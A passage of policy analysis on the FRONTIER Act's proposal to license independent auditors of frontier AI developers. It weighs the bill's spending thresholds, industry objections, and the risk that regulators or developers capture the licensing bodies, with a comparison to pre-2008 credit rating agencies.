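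The cost to small developers is easier to deal with. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, defends the spending thresholds as a way to spare smaller companies unnecessary red tape. If an audit cost $5 million a year, it would be at most 1.5% of the AI spending of a developer that only just qualified. But the government could only raise the thresholds by regulation, not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law to cover developers that learned to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

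Larger companies have objected too. An earlier draft of the federal bill included fines of $1 million per violation, and the industry complained about its auditing and data-sharing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Developers, evaluators or politicians could also capture whoever licenses the evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, with the government approving its standards. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* would have separate bodies set standards, license evaluators, assign work and settle disputes. This separation would make it harder for anyone to control the whole system, but most of these bodies don't exist yet, and each would need some of the same scarce experts.

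The FRONTIER Act would instead have an under secretary, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, license evaluators. An administration friendly to the developers could license weak evaluators, or revoke a critic's licence on the ground that new technology had made its methods obsolete. Expert panels would advise on these decisions, but the under secretary would make them. Licensing could also protect bad evaluators by limiting competition. The credit rating agencies that gave top grades to risky mortgage debt before 2008 had official recognition from the American government, and banks kept paying them for ratings.
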